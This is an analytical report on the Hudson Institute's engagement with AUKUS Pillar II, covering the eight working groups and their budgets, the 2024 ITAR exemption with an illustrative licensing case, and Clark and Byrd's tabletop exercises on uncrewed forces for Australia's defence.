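# The Hudson Institute on AUKUS Pillar II and allied cooperation on AI and autonomy

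## What AUKUS Pillar II is and how Hudson has engaged with it

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced by Scott Morrison, Boris Johnson and Joe Biden on 15 September 2021. It has two pillars. Pillar I is meant to give Australia conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other military technologies the three countries want to develop together, including artificial intelligence, underwater drones and hypersonic missiles. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, has followed AUKUS since its first weeks, and some Hudson fellows have come to think Pillar II could matter sooner than Pillar I.

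### The two pillars

The submarines got most of the press attention, partly because the three leaders announced them without warning France. Australia already had a contract with France's Naval Group for 12 diesel-electric boats, worth US$66 billion according to Security and Defence PLuS's *AUKUS Briefing Book* (2023). In 2023 the partners published a plan for the submarines that runs to 2053, which they have since revised. Kent (2026), in *U.S. Commits to Sale of 3 In-Service Virginia Nuclear Subs to Australia*, reported that Australia would buy three used American Virginia-class boats instead of two used and one new.

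Pillar II started out much vaguer. The leaders' joint statement of September 2021 named four technology areas: cyber, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and undersea capabilities beyond the submarines. In April 2022 the White House announced four more subjects: hypersonics, electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing. Each of the eight now has a working group. In *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, a Congressional Research Service background report for US legislators, Nicastro (2024) describes them roughly as follows.

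| Working group | Since | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea capabilities | 2021 | Underwater systems other than crewed submarines, including drones that a submarine can launch and recover through its torpedo tubes |
| Quantum technologies | 2021 | Military uses of quantum physics, starting with navigation and timing where GPS is unreliable |
| Artificial intelligence and autonomy | 2021 | Software for faster and more precise decisions, and defence against an enemy's AI |
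| Advanced cyber | 2021 | Protection of military networks and of the companies that supply the navies |
| Hypersonic and counter-hypersonic capabilities | 2022 | Manoeuvrable weapons that fly at Mach 5 or faster, and defences against them |
| Electronic warfare | 2022 | Jamming, resisting jamming, and listening in on an enemy's signals |
| Innovation | 2022 | Quicker military use of commercial technology |
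| Information sharing | 2022 | Quicker exchange of sensitive information, first of all for the other groups |

In one example of the AI group's work, the governments announced in December 2023 that they had demonstrated common algorithms on several systems, including the P-8A patrol aircraft, to process data from each country's sonobuoys (floating listening devices that aircraft drop to find submarines). So a good part of "AI cooperation" here means getting one country's software to work on another country's data.

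Parliament of Australia's *AUKUS Pillar 2* traces Pillar II to The Technical Cooperation Program, an older arrangement among the Five Eyes countries (the three AUKUS partners plus Canada and New Zealand).

### Who runs it and who pays

*Developing industry capability and partnerships for AUKUS Pillar 2*, a paper by the Australian employers' association Ai Group, describes AUKUS as simply a framework agreement in which three countries commit to working towards shared goals. The working groups coordinate, but each government keeps control of its own budget and purchasing. In the United States, the National Security Council, the State Department and the Defense Department all take part. Congress has tried to make officials accountable through its defence authorisation act for 2024, which required the State Department to appoint a senior AUKUS adviser and the Defense Department to name a senior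 civilian official, and ordered progress reports every two years. The Pentagon said in late 2023 that many of the activities were classified, so outsiders can check only some of the work.

The governments have also set up a forum for defence companies and a network for investors, and they run "innovation challenges" to find commercial technology that all three militaries could use.

Little money is budgeted under the AUKUS name. For the 2024 financial year, Nicastro reports, the Pentagon requested $25 million for AUKUS innovation projects. Congress provided half of that, plus $14.7 million for "AUKUS and coalition warfare" under another programme. For 2025, the Pentagon requested about $79.8 million, of which $10 million was for a shared computing environment that could handle several levels of classification. The rest was for new projects in AI, the tracking of hypersonic weapons at sea,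 and hypersonic cruise missiles launched from aircraft. By comparison, Australia has earmarked A$12.8 billion for uncrewed systems between 2025 and 2035, or more than A$1 billion a year.

These American figures are best treated as a minimum, because other Pentagon accounts, such as those for hypersonic weapons, may fund Pillar II work without being labelled as such. That makes the total hard to estimate, including for companies. The Strategist's *AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast* argues that without visible budgets for the pillar, companies can hardly judge when or how to invest.

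### What a shared project needs

Suppose an American company wants to build an underwater drone in Australia with British navigation equipment. A guest at one of Hudson's panels described a similar real case. The company first needs permission to export. The US rules, ITAR, cover technical data and services as well as finished weapons, so an American engineer who explains a controlled design to an Australian colleague may need a licence. Passing the design on to the British supplier can require further approval. Since 2024, the AUKUS exemption has removed the licence requirement for many items and approved users, but not all. Nicastro points out that export controls affect Pillar II more than the submarines because its aims, activities and participants are more diffuse, so more transfers are subject to the rules.

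Permission is of no use if the three militaries want different things. A drone that suits the Royal Navy's patrols in the North Atlantic may lack the range Australia needs to watch the seas to its north, and a compromise may suit neither. Dean and Nason (2025) think the governments chose technologies without first deciding which strategic needs they were meant to serve, and that Pillar II "remains a solution in search of a problem".

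Bryce Barros, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), proposes a remedy in ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026). The partners would start with an operational problem they share and check whether their existing or planned equipment, a change in tactics, or better links between their forces could solve it. They would experiment only on whatever these could not solve.

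Finally, research money can pay for a trial, but a fleet needs a purchase decision, which each AUKUS government makes for itself. In October 2026, the Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) announced that some new payloads for Australian uncrewed vessels would take part in a Pillar II exercise in San Diego. This is progress in testing, but it doesn't commit any of the three governments to an order. Barros argues that counting demonstrations is therefore not enough, and would measure the pillar by how well equipment performs against agreed needs and how long it takes to get from an agreed need to first fielding.

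### The people at Hudson

Most of Hudson's work on Pillar II comes from its Center for Defense Concepts and Technology. Bryan Clark directs the centre and appears in nearly every item below. Dan Patt, a senior fellow there, has written with Clark on how a military can use exercises, messaging and new equipment to learn what risks an opponent will accept. David Byrd, a fellow, works on the military uses of AI and on how new technology changes force design, the number and mix of units a military plans to have.

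Hudson's Japan Chair took up the subject later. Kenneth Weinstein, Hudson's president emeritus, holds the chair, and Masashi Murano is a senior fellow there. Their interest follows from the AUKUS governments' announcement in April 2024 that they were considering cooperation with Japan on Pillar II projects.

Because Hudson recommends buying more of a certain kind of weapon, readers may ask who benefits. Before joining Hudson, Byrd supported work on technology strategy for the arms maker Lockheed Martin, according to the biography in Clark and Byrd's *Pickets, Pouncers, and Protectors*, which Hudson published in December 2025. One of Hudson's panels also included an executive of Anduril, which sells uncrewed systems to Australia. Both facts are public, and they don't make the arguments wrong. They also don't show whether defence companies fund Hudson, which would matter more than a past job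 or a panel appearance.

### From submarine alternatives to uncrewed systems

Hudson's record on AUKUS consists mostly of panels, and for most of them the event page has a paragraph or two written to draw an audience. These notices are fairly good evidence of what Hudson thought worth discussing at the time, but poor evidence of what the speakers said.

Hudson's early work on AUKUS covered the partnership as a whole. Its opinion piece *Aukus Is the Indo-Pacific Pact of the Future* drew on an interview with Morrison soon after the announcement. It presented AUKUS as a flexible partnership of technology powers and a possible model for other alliances. On 9 November 2021 Hudson aired *What's Next for AUKUS?*, a discussion with Arthur Sinodinos, then Australia's ambassador in Washington.

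Clark's first panel on the subject, Hudson's *AUKUS: A Model for Other US Allies and Partners?* (2021), followed that month. He appeared with John Lee, another Hudson fellow, and Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. Hudson's page gives the date of the online premiere, 23 November; the event took place on 18 November, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *AUKUS* (2021). In his own summary, Sokolski said that bad implementation could undermine the deal's core goals, but that if the partners avoided the pitfalls, it could become a model for agreements with South Korea, Japan and Europe.

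In March, the panel *Opportunities for Applying the AUKUS Model in South Korea* (2022) considered whether Seoul and Tokyo, where some leaders wanted nuclear submarines, would do better with advanced non-nuclear weapons against ships and submarines. In September, Clark also took part in *The US-Australia Alliance on the Anniversary of AUKUS* (2022) with the Australian MP Andrew Hastie and the American congressman Mike Gallagher. Hudson offers a transcript of the September event.

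By October 2022 Hudson was asking the same question about Australia itself. According to the notice for *Making AUKUS Work* (2022), the agreement had "yielded few discernible results" after a year, and analysts saw few ways to build nuclear submarines in Australia before the late 2030s. Clark's guests were Marcus Hellyer, then at ASPI, and Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, which studies air power. The notice listed what Australia might get within a decade instead, starting with bombers and long-range missiles, then American-built nuclear submarines with dual crews, and finally large uncrewed vehicles.

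Uncrewed systems had become prominent by 1 February 2024, when Clark and Patt joined four Australian defence officials for *Raising AUKUS Pillar Two* (2024). The officials came from the army, the navy, the air force and the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, the defence department's innovation office. The notice described uncrewed systems as one of the pillar's foundations. It also described the pillar as more likely than the submarines to affect Australia's forces in the near term.

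Hudson was still discussing the submarines on 16 May 2024, when Clark and Hellyer met again, with Chris Bassler of the research organisation MITRE, for *AUKUS Challenges and Opportunities* (2024). In its notice for the event, Hudson called AUKUS "a qualified success" because it had lowered barriers to sharing technology and improved allied training. Hudson also warned of late maintenance facilities, tight budgets and Australian reluctance to buy American submarines, and offered Pillar II as a way to keep up momentum. This verdict was much warmer than the one of October 2022, but the notice is too brief to give readers much basis for judging whether the change was deserved.

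The panel of 28 August 2024, Hudson Institute's *AUKUS Pillar 2* (2024), is more useful because Hudson published a full transcript, although it is machine-generated and lightly edited, with some odd errors. Weinstein moderated, and the panelists were Murano, Byrd, Phoebe Greentree of the Australian embassy and Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer.

Byrd's opening remarks are the clearest short explanation of why Hudson's fellows care about AI and autonomy. China is building ships, aircraft and missiles faster than the United States, and its missiles push valuable American forces further east, where they take longer to respond. China also applies pressure short of war, such as by harassing trade routes, and countering this takes a constant presence. The United States has a small number of expensive ships and aircraft that it is reluctant to risk on such duty. Byrd argued for "adaptability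 at scale", meaning large forces that commanders can use creatively, with decoys and deception, so that Chinese leaders become less sure a war would go to plan. He did not think the allies could solve the problem by building more, because they could not match China one for one however much they built.

The argument's last step, that uncertainty leads to restraint, is doubtful. Byrd had only a few minutes and offered no evidence for it, and in their later study Clark and Byrd concede that defenders often underestimate the losses an aggressor will accept.

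Brose said Pillar I makes sense with these three members because they have particular reason to share nuclear submarine technology. Pillar II has the same members without the same rationale, and he thought this was partly why it had "struggled a bit". He would choose partners, including Japan, project by project. He also praised Anduril's work with the Australian government as the kind of project the pillar needed. He fairly called that comment highly self-interested and biased, but his point about membership doesn't depend on Anduril's sales to Australia.

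Hudson's China Center held a more ceremonial event, which also has a transcript. Hudson fellow Miles Yu hosted Johnson, Morrison and former US secretary of state Mike Pompeo as architects of AUKUS.

*Pickets, Pouncers, and Protectors*, a long study, is by far the most substantial item. Clark and Byrd used tabletop exercises to work out how Australia could deter an attack with the money and people it is likely to have. Nearly all the changes they propose are to uncrewed forces. The study is about Australian force design, and its executive summary does not mention AUKUS. It is relevant because Australia might first buy some systems from allies such as the United States, then build them at home while drawing on a common allied supply chain. Clark and Byrd say that their proposed force is "probably not the exact right answer", so the study is more useful as evidence of what might work than as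 a prediction.

Clark has kept writing on the subject, and Hudson Institute's *Australia* page lists two commentaries by him, one written with Peter Dean, who called Pillar II a solution in search of a problem, and two others. On 30 May 2026, as the AUKUS partners announced a new joint project, Clark went on the BBC to explain what uncrewed vehicles might do for AUKUS. Hudson's *Uncrewed Systems and a New AUKUS Security Project* (2026) is a one-sentence notice of the interview and does not name the project. It was probably the uncrewed submarine effort, due for delivery in 2027, that the Taiwanese outlet TechNews covered eleven days later in *美英澳協定開發無人潛艇，預定 2027 年出貨* (2026).

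## Export controls: what practitioners report and what the rules allow

Until 2024, an American company that wanted to send military technology to Australia or the UK usually had to apply for a licence case by case. Speakers at Hudson's August 2024 panel praised Congress for changing that. The AUKUS exemption covers most ordinary defence trade, but it probably does less for Pillar II, because some of the technologies the pillar is supposed to develop still need a licence.

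### Licensing before 2024

The State Department runs ITAR, which includes the US Munitions List, a catalogue of weapons, vehicles, electronics and related know-how. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* distinguishes company sales, which ITAR governs, from government-to-government sales, which follow a separate process under the same law.

A company needed an export licence to send hardware abroad and a manufacturing agreement for production there. Continuing technical help usually required a "technical assistance agreement". Anything a foreign customer made with American technical data could also fall under ITAR, an effect critics call the ITAR "taint".

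Canada already had its own exemptions. Australia and the UK tried to get closer to Canada's position through treaties in 2007, and again in 2017, when Congress added them to the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal grouping meant to bring allied defence industries closer. In *AUKUS enablers*, an August 2024 report from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Greenwalt and Corben judge that neither step produced the defence free-trade zone Australia wanted.

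### The reform, step by step

In December 2023, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024. Section 1343 required the president to exempt most defence trade with Australia and the UK from licensing once he determined that their export controls were comparable to American ones. Section 1344 called for faster licensing of trade the exemption did not cover, and also applied to Canada.

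The comparability test meant the allies had to change their laws first. Australia argued that its controls were already good enough, but in 2024 it passed two acts that brought them closer to the American model. The UK created an open licence for AUKUS trade. Greenwalt and Corben regret that the partners copied the American system instead of writing a common one, and report fears in industry that Australia has imported some of ITAR's problems.

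The Commerce Department, which controls less sensitive goods under separate rules, acted first. In April 2024 it dropped many licence requirements for the two allies and expected this to affect more than 1,800 existing licences, according to Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (2026). The State Department certified the allies' controls as comparable on 15 August 2024 and published its interim rule five days later. The AUKUS exemption took effect on 1 September.

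A transfer has to meet several conditions to qualify:

- It must go to, or stay within, the territory of the three countries.
- Each party must be a registered US person or company, a government department, or an "authorised user". Authorised users are mostly British and Australian organisations that both their own government and Washington have vetted.
- The item must not be on the Excluded Technologies List.
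- The value must be below the level at which the law requires notice to Congress, and the transfer must not involve making "significant military equipment" abroad.

The exporter must also put a standard statement about permitted destinations on the paperwork. By December 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users.

The Excluded Technologies List has fewer than 30 entries, but some are very broad. One covers most items under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international arrangement to limit the spread of missiles and large drones, and probably includes much of Pillar II's hypersonic work. The list also has entries for classified jamming equipment, some underwater sensors, and the engineering know-how behind crewed submarines. Its entries for cluster munitions and parts unique to the F-22 fighter will matter to few people working on Pillar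 II.

In its May 2024 draft of the list, the State Department proposed a specific exclusion for source code and another for manufacturing know-how related to classified uncrewed vessels. It dropped both in August and took flight control systems for drones out of the missile entry, according to the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). After consulting the Pentagon, it also added an exclusion for certain classified equipment for electronic intelligence.

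For exports that still need a licence, the department is supposed to decide within 45 days, or within 30 days when the export relates to an agreement between governments. The 30-day limit applies only "to the extent practicable", and neither limit applies when Congress must certify the sale.

The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 30 December, did not change the Excluded Technologies List. It added British and Australian government departments to the exemption, so they no longer had to appear on the list of authorised users, and created a second exemption for contractors who support the three countries' forces on deployment elsewhere. One commenter had objected that the entry on submarine know-how would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS. The State Department kept the entry, saying it needed to keep reviewing such transfers to protect critical technologies. It has promised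 to review the whole Excluded Technologies List every year for the first five years.

In February 2026, senior Australian and American officials exchanged letters saying they would use their existing exemptions as much as possible. The letters did not change the law, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). The letters suggest that officials thought projects were still applying for licences they didn't need, although they may have had other reasons for writing.

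### An invented case

Suppose a company in Boston has written software that lets an underwater vehicle plan its route, avoid obstacles and decide when to surface. It wants to send the software to a company in Adelaide that is building the vehicle for the Australian navy. The vehicle weighs ten tonnes and can run for a week without contact.

ITAR almost certainly applies. Since 15 September 2025 the munitions list has included any uncrewed, untethered vessel over 3,000 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes) designed to run without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. The US Department of State (2025) explains that military tasking information is typically out of date after about a day, and that a vessel travelling at three knots covers roughly 70 nautical miles in that time. The same rule created an exemption for civil uses such as research and search and rescue, but it does not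 help here because it stops at 8,000 pounds and does not allow a foreign buyer to take ownership.

The Boston company must be registered with the State Department. The Adelaide company and any Australian subcontractor that gets access to the controlled code must be authorised users. If any firm in the transaction is unvetted, the exemption is not available for that transaction.

Then the Boston company has to go through what is actually in the package.

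| Part of the package | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Route planning and obstacle avoidance, including the source code | No licence |
| Software for sonar that tracks and identifies other vessels | May need a licence, because the list excludes some underwater acoustic systems and their technical data |
| Engineering know-how for parts used only in classified methods of making the vehicle harder to detect | Licence |
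| Classified jamming equipment | Licence |
| Anti-tamper features made under a Pentagon protection plan | Licence if sent separately, but not if already installed in the part they protect |

Autonomy software that only steers the vehicle probably doesn't need an export licence. But a navy is likely to want a vehicle that can find submarines, which requires software that interprets sonar. Software is more likely to need a licence the more directly it supports combat.

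Building the vehicle in Adelaide could cause a separate problem. If it counts as significant military equipment, the exemption does not cover its manufacture in Australia, even if all the code could be transferred freely, so the Boston company would need a manufacturing agreement. A very large shipment might also require notice to Congress, although the State Department tells companies to calculate the value per shipment, not for the whole contract.

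The finished vehicle would remain under ITAR because its makers used American technical data. The Adelaide company could send it to an authorised user in Britain if the transfer met the other conditions, but would need American approval to sell it to a third country such as Japan. The department refused one commenter's request for a general licence that would let AUKUS partners share unclassified items with NATO and Five Eyes countries.

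If the Boston company does need a licence, it may not wait long. The State Department reported an average of 16.6 days for requests involving items on the Excluded Technologies List. The fast track covers only exports from the United States, so if a British firm wants to send an excluded American component on to Adelaide, its request does not get the same deadline.

An export that gets its licence quickly may still need another approval, because the Pentagon has its own process for deciding which technology it will release to foreign governments. GAO (2026), the auditing arm of Congress, reported that officials had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms to that process by May 2026 and expected to finish the rest by November.

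### What the Hudson panel said about the rules

The panel met four days before the exemption took effect, so the speakers could judge the new rules only on paper.

Brose, who had worked on the 2017 industrial-base reforms as a Senate aide, was the most enthusiastic. According to the Hudson Institute's transcript, he called the changes "as significant as anything that has been done in the ITAR world" and said Congress deserved more of the credit than it had received. But he said much remained to be done, and named uncrewed undersea systems and electronic warfare as areas where limits still held back cooperation.

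The August rule partly supports Brose's complaint. The remaining limits on electronic warfare mostly concern classified equipment, but that is a real restriction because much of the useful equipment in that field is likely to be classified. His complaint about undersea systems is harder to assess. The department had dropped one of the main restrictions on uncrewed vessels eight days earlier, but it kept those on some sonar and on classified ways to avoid detection. Brose may have meant the remaining restrictions, or he may have been thinking of the May draft. He gave no example of a project that the rules had delayed, and Anduril would gain from looser rules.

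After a lawyer in the audience asked how export rules might affect work with Japan, Weinstein cited Greenwalt and Corben and asked Byrd how big an obstacle the Excluded Technologies List was. Byrd said he was not very familiar with the legislation and talked instead about joint experiments and early testing, which would let each country's forces get to know a technology and find out whether they needed something different from it.

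This is good advice, but it doesn't avoid the export problem, because engineers at an early test often see technical data that ITAR covers. Corben similarly said in *Export Compliance Daily*'s "AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says" (2025) that the controls can determine whether an Australian technician is "even allowed to look at" a technology.

Hudson does not appear to have published a paper devoted to ITAR. Its public position comes from panels like this one and passages in longer works.

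### How much of an obstacle ITAR is

Greenwalt and Corben estimate that the reforms would free about 70 percent by volume, or 80 percent by value, of defence trade between Australia and the United States. They welcome this, but think it will mostly help everyday trade in established equipment. In their view, the list deliberately leaves out technologies that both pillars need, which would create a free-trade zone that is "AUKUS by country, but not by technology".

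They also worry that commercial companies new to military work, which Pillar II needs, may decide that one defence contract is not worth having ITAR apply to their products. A licence exemption doesn't help much, because the product still comes under ITAR. Greenwalt and Corben want the United States to treat jointly developed technology differently from technology it already owns, and to adopt a strong presumption in favour of sharing missile-related items that Pillar II needs.

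Their report's one weakness is that it was written about the proposed exemption, before the State Department dropped the exclusions for source code and for know-how on classified uncrewed vessels. Those changes help AI and autonomy in particular, so the report is now probably too pessimistic about that part of the pillar, though it is more accurate on missiles.

The State Department's figures look more encouraging. Over three months, the department checked licence requests for Australia and the UK against the list of excluded items and found that about 18 percent involved items on it. Perkins Coie describes this as 18 percent of proposed transfers, but a company already using the exemption has no reason to file a request, so its transfers aren't counted. The figure also leaves out transfers that fail for other reasons, such as an unvetted subcontractor. It isn't broken down by technology,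 so the share for Pillar II could be far higher.

People have arguably exaggerated the ITAR problem. Anduril moved American designs to Australia for its Ghost Shark underwater vehicle under a contract that began more than two years before the exemption. An average wait of 16.6 days is also short compared with the years it takes to develop a weapon. Clark and Byrd write that the US military has already shared many relevant technologies with its AUKUS allies. Faster licences would not fix the lack of focus that they largely blame for the pillar's modest results outside undersea systems. They also point out that the Pentagon has not adopted a formal programme around any British or Australian Pillar II technology.

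Anduril is a well-funded company with a government paying half the development costs, so its experience may not be a good guide to that of a small firm without export lawyers. The average wait also excludes the time companies spend preparing applications and the projects they never start because they expect trouble.

The controls are also meant to keep military secrets, such as those about submarines and sonar, from China and Russia. Each additional company with access adds to the risk of a leak. Two commenters opposed the exemption outright because they thought it could lead to unsecured trade in munitions. The State Department relies on vetting to reduce the risk of leaks for most items, and on individual review for the most sensitive ones. That seems sensible in principle, and the dispute is mostly about how many items should require individual review. Outsiders can't settle it because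 the damage a leak would do depends on classified details.

### The assumption in Hudson's study

Clark and Byrd assumed in their study that AUKUS "would likely make almost all relevant allied technologies available" to Australia's armed forces, leaving money and personnel as the main constraints.

The assumption is plausible if "available" means that Australia can eventually buy the equipment. An item on the Excluded Technologies List needs a licence, but the United States may well grant one, and Australia can also buy directly from the US government. The study looks ahead to 2035, so there is plenty of time for approvals.

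The assumption is weaker if "available" means that Australian companies can freely build and modify the equipment. Clark and Byrd recommend production in Australia, but this is where the exemption is most restrictive. It does not cover the manufacture of significant military equipment outside the United States, and it excludes know-how for several kinds of weapon. Australia could still get permission for much of this work, but an American government could refuse or attach conditions. This matters especially in the study's scenario, in which Australia defends itself while American forces are busy elsewhere. Australia would want to replace and adapt its uncrewed systems quickly, without waiting for Washington to approve each change.

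## Hudson's tabletop exercises on uncrewed forces for Australia

Clark and Byrd assume that Australia would have to act alone because they doubt that American help would arrive in time. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would probably keep its nearby forces in Northeast Asia, and reinforcements would take weeks or months. Clark and Byrd therefore recommend a new strategy and a different fleet of uncrewed systems, though their exercises are much better evidence for the fleet than for the strategy.

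### Denial and cost imposition

Since 2023, Australia's official strategy has been deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that it cannot succeed. Clark and Byrd think Australia cannot achieve this. They estimate that countering an air campaign from the north would take a dozen frigates or destroyers and nearly 100 fighters, allowing for ships and aircraft under repair. That is about as many as Australia plans to have, and would leave few to deal with submarines or attacks on shipping. If Australia bought more fighters and tankers to stop bombers, it would have less to spend on other threats, and an attacker could choose one of those instead.

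They also rule out deterrence by punishment, because Australia has neither the economy nor the firepower to threaten a large country with serious harm. That leaves cost imposition, which means making an attack too costly or too slow to be worth it, even if it could succeed. Australia could then spread its money across defending against the most likely kinds of attack.

Some supporters of denial see this as a weaker form of the same strategy. Clark and Byrd answer that denial is binary, because an attack is either feasible or it isn't. That seems too simple, since attackers have to guess their chances, and a defence that raises their expected losses will usually lower those chances too. Courtney Stewart of ASPI, writing in The Strategist's *NDS 2026*, describes Australia's strategy of denial as "raising the costs of coercion". The distinction still matters for planning, because a force meant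 to stop one kind of attack has to be concentrated, while a force meant to increase an attacker's losses in every kind has to be spread out.

The weak step is judging what losses an attacker would refuse to accept. Clark and Byrd admit the difficulty but offer two reasons for optimism. First, Australia would not be a vital interest for the attacker in the way Ukraine is for Russia, so the attacker's leaders could give up without much embarrassment. Second, Australia could learn those leaders' limits through a long campaign of probing. It would hold an unusual exercise, show a new weapon or create an electronic effect that only the opponent can detect, then use the reaction to plan its next move.

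Byrd had described part of this idea on the August 2024 panel, while the war games were still under way. According to the Hudson Institute's transcript, he wanted decoy and deception campaigns that would show how China detects allied forces and what it does in response, and that would also help prepare for deception in wartime. He did not think it would be enough to "hold everything in reserve and break glass once the shooting starts".

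Probing could well show which Australian weapons or deployments worry Chinese planners. It is much less likely to show how many ships Chinese leaders would accept losing in a war. An opponent can also hide or fake its reaction if it suspects a probe.

The argument about vital interests also fits badly with the scenario. In the exercises, the attack on Australia happens during a war over Taiwan. If attacking Australia helped China win that war, for example by keeping Australian forces busy, its leaders might accept far heavier losses than they would in a dispute with Australia alone. Cost imposition is probably more promising against limited coercion than against the war Hudson gamed. Denial is still no more affordable, though, and a force that failed to deter an attack could still help fight it.

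### Scale and adaptability

Byrd's phrase "adaptability at scale" combines two claims about uncrewed systems, and the one about scale is mostly about personnel. One operator with a support crew can run several vehicles at once, and the vehicles can sit in storage while operators train on simulators. A crewed ship has to go to sea regularly to keep its crew proficient. This matters to Australia, whose armed forces missed their recruiting target by 20 percent in 2024.

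The claim about adaptability depends on having many small vehicles, each with one or two functions, that commanders can recombine.

For air defence, Clark and Byrd would put a few real missile launchers and a larger number of decoys on uncrewed vessels north of Australia. The launchers can fire missiles with a range of either about 10 nautical miles or more than 100. Enemy planners could not tell which launchers were loaded, so they would have to assume the longer range and send their bombers around, leaving fewer routes for Australian fighters to guard. Clark and Byrd expect the decoys to fool enemy surveillance for no more than a few hours, though they should work better against incoming missiles.

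Submarines would face a similar combination. Acoustic sensors on the seabed would detect a submarine, one drone would drop sonobuoys to track it, and another would drop a small torpedo. The torpedo probably wouldn't sink the submarine but should force it to break off and leave.

Clark and Byrd sort the whole force into the three groups named in their title. Pickets are mostly uncrewed and operate far forward, where they detect an enemy and make the first small attacks. Pouncers, some of them crewed, delay or stop any enemy forces that get past the pickets. Protectors are mainly crewed ships and air defences that stay close to cities and bases.

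### What people and machines would decide

In this concept, people choose the targets, while machines increasingly decide how to reach them, exactly when to attack and whether to use, say, a missile or jamming. Pickets could search and track automatically but should attack only when ordered.

AI would also help with planning. A commander would describe the mission, the likely threat, the available forces and the rules for using force. Software would then look for suitable combinations of units, perhaps through an auction like the one ride-sharing apps use to match drivers with passengers. A language model trained on reports of past operations might do the same job. The software would simulate the best options and suggest a few plans, and the commander would choose one or ask for another run. People would still decide how many casualties and how much risk to accept. Clark and Byrd add that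 commanders should sometimes choose a less effective plan, because the enemy's software may predict the best one.

An order has to reach the picket, however. Clark and Byrd would station crewed patrol vessels nearby to give such orders, and planning software would help junior officers carry on if they lost contact with headquarters. Jamming could still cut the link between the patrol vessel and the picket. A picket that lost contact would have to hold its fire unless someone had authorised the attack in advance. The exercises did not test how often this would happen.

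### How the exercises worked

Hudson held one exercise in Japan and a second in Australia. The players were military officers and defence civilians from the United States, Japan and Australia, along with some technical experts from industry. In the scenario, set in 2035, American forces were trying to break a blockade of Taiwan and Japanese forces were defending Japan, so neither could help Australia.

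Three teams played Australia. All had the same crewed forces, including two nuclear-powered submarines, 15 frigates and destroyers, and 72 F-35A fighters. One team had large uncrewed systems with long endurance, another had small systems that each did one job, and the third had a mixture. Each team's uncrewed fleet was limited to about A$8.5 billion for procurement and 7,500 people, roughly half the personnel Australia hopes to add by 2035.

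Each team faced two experts playing the attacker. The experts followed a script but could depart from it where that made sense. The attacker's forces included 46 frigates and destroyers, 28 submarines and two aircraft carriers.

The game covered nine months in four turns:

1. The attacker harassed shipping and tested Australia's air defences, and the Australian teams could fire only in self-defence.
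2. It attacked shipping, undersea infrastructure and uncrewed systems.
3. It struck northern Australia and tried to seize outlying islands. From this turn on, the Australian teams could attack enemy forces anywhere.
4. It kept up its attacks and tried to cut off Australia's main ports.

In each turn, the teams first divided their whole force among the areas they wanted to defend. They then fought two or three of nine possible battles, such as a submarine hunt in the Bali Sea. Software calculated the results using probabilities and limited how many targets each sensor could follow. After the second turn, the teams could exchange their uncrewed systems for others within the same limits on money and people.

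### What the teams changed and what Hudson recommends

The team with small systems changed the most. It gave up all 630 of its small undersea vehicles and 6,000 small aerial drones, and bought 15 uncrewed ships of about 300 tons, 40 large undersea vehicles and 12 long-endurance aircraft. The team with large systems added 245 small undersea vehicles and 2,000 small aerial drones. Clark and Byrd say that the teams converged on larger systems with a modest number of smaller ones. That describes the small-systems team well, but the other team's purchases suggest that players mostly wanted a mixture.

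Small vehicles can't travel far enough to reach the straits around Indonesia by themselves, so something larger has to carry them. The teams also planned in case Indonesia refused access to its territory. They loaded small craft and air-defence launchers onto medium-sized uncrewed ships, but this used much of the surface fleet and left fewer vessels to hunt submarines.

The table compares the starting fleets with the average after the exchange and with the fleet Hudson finally proposed.

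| Uncrewed system | Large-systems team, start | Small-systems team, start | Mixed team, start | Average after exchange | Final proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface vessels of about 300 tons | 8 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Extra-large undersea vehicles, such as Ghost Shark | 10 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 50 |
| Large undersea vehicles, such as Speartooth | 50 | 0 | 30 | 17 | 100 |
| Small undersea vehicles | 0 | 630 | 500 | 250 | 500 |
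| Medium-altitude, long-endurance aircraft | 24 | 0 | 12 | 19 | 18 |
| Combat drones that fly with fighters, such as Ghost Bat | 36 | 0 | 36 | 37 | 30 |
| Small aerial drones | 0 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 3,667 | 3,000 |

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The large-systems team supposedly started with ten extra-large undersea vehicles, made no change, yet ended with five. Perhaps the two exercises began with different fleets, but the study does not explain the discrepancy. Clark and Byrd call the numbers from the exchange "directionally accurate but not quantitatively precise".

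That can't account for the 50 extra-large undersea vehicles in the final proposal. At A$40 million each, they would cost A$2 billion, more than any other item. Players said they would buy more of them if prices fell or budgets grew, but they said the same about combat drones, and Hudson's final number for those went down. The increase must come mainly from Hudson's analysis after the games, which Clark and Byrd do not detail. Anduril makes one of the two vehicles they name as examples, which is another reason to want to see that analysis.

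Outside the uncrewed fleet, the proposal adds only three refuelling aircraft, four short-range air defence batteries and 20 decoys. It also drops six planned Large Optionally Crewed Surface Vessels, which the players found too expensive to lose and too few to spread out.

Clark and Byrd's figures don't quite support their claim that Australia could pay for all this from the A$12.8 billion it had earmarked for uncrewed systems, even if only 70 percent went on procurement. They put the procurement share at A$8.7 billion in their budget table, slightly more than in the exercises. Their unit prices and quantities come to about A$8.35 billion for the uncrewed systems. The aircraft and air defences add A$2.3 billion, and dropping the large vessels saves A$1.5 billion, which brings the total to about A$9.15 billion. That exceeds the procurement share by A$445 million, which appears at the bottom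 of their table as a net cost. The overrun of 5 percent is small when so many of the prices are guesses, but the budget has no room for higher prices.

### What the exercises can and cannot show

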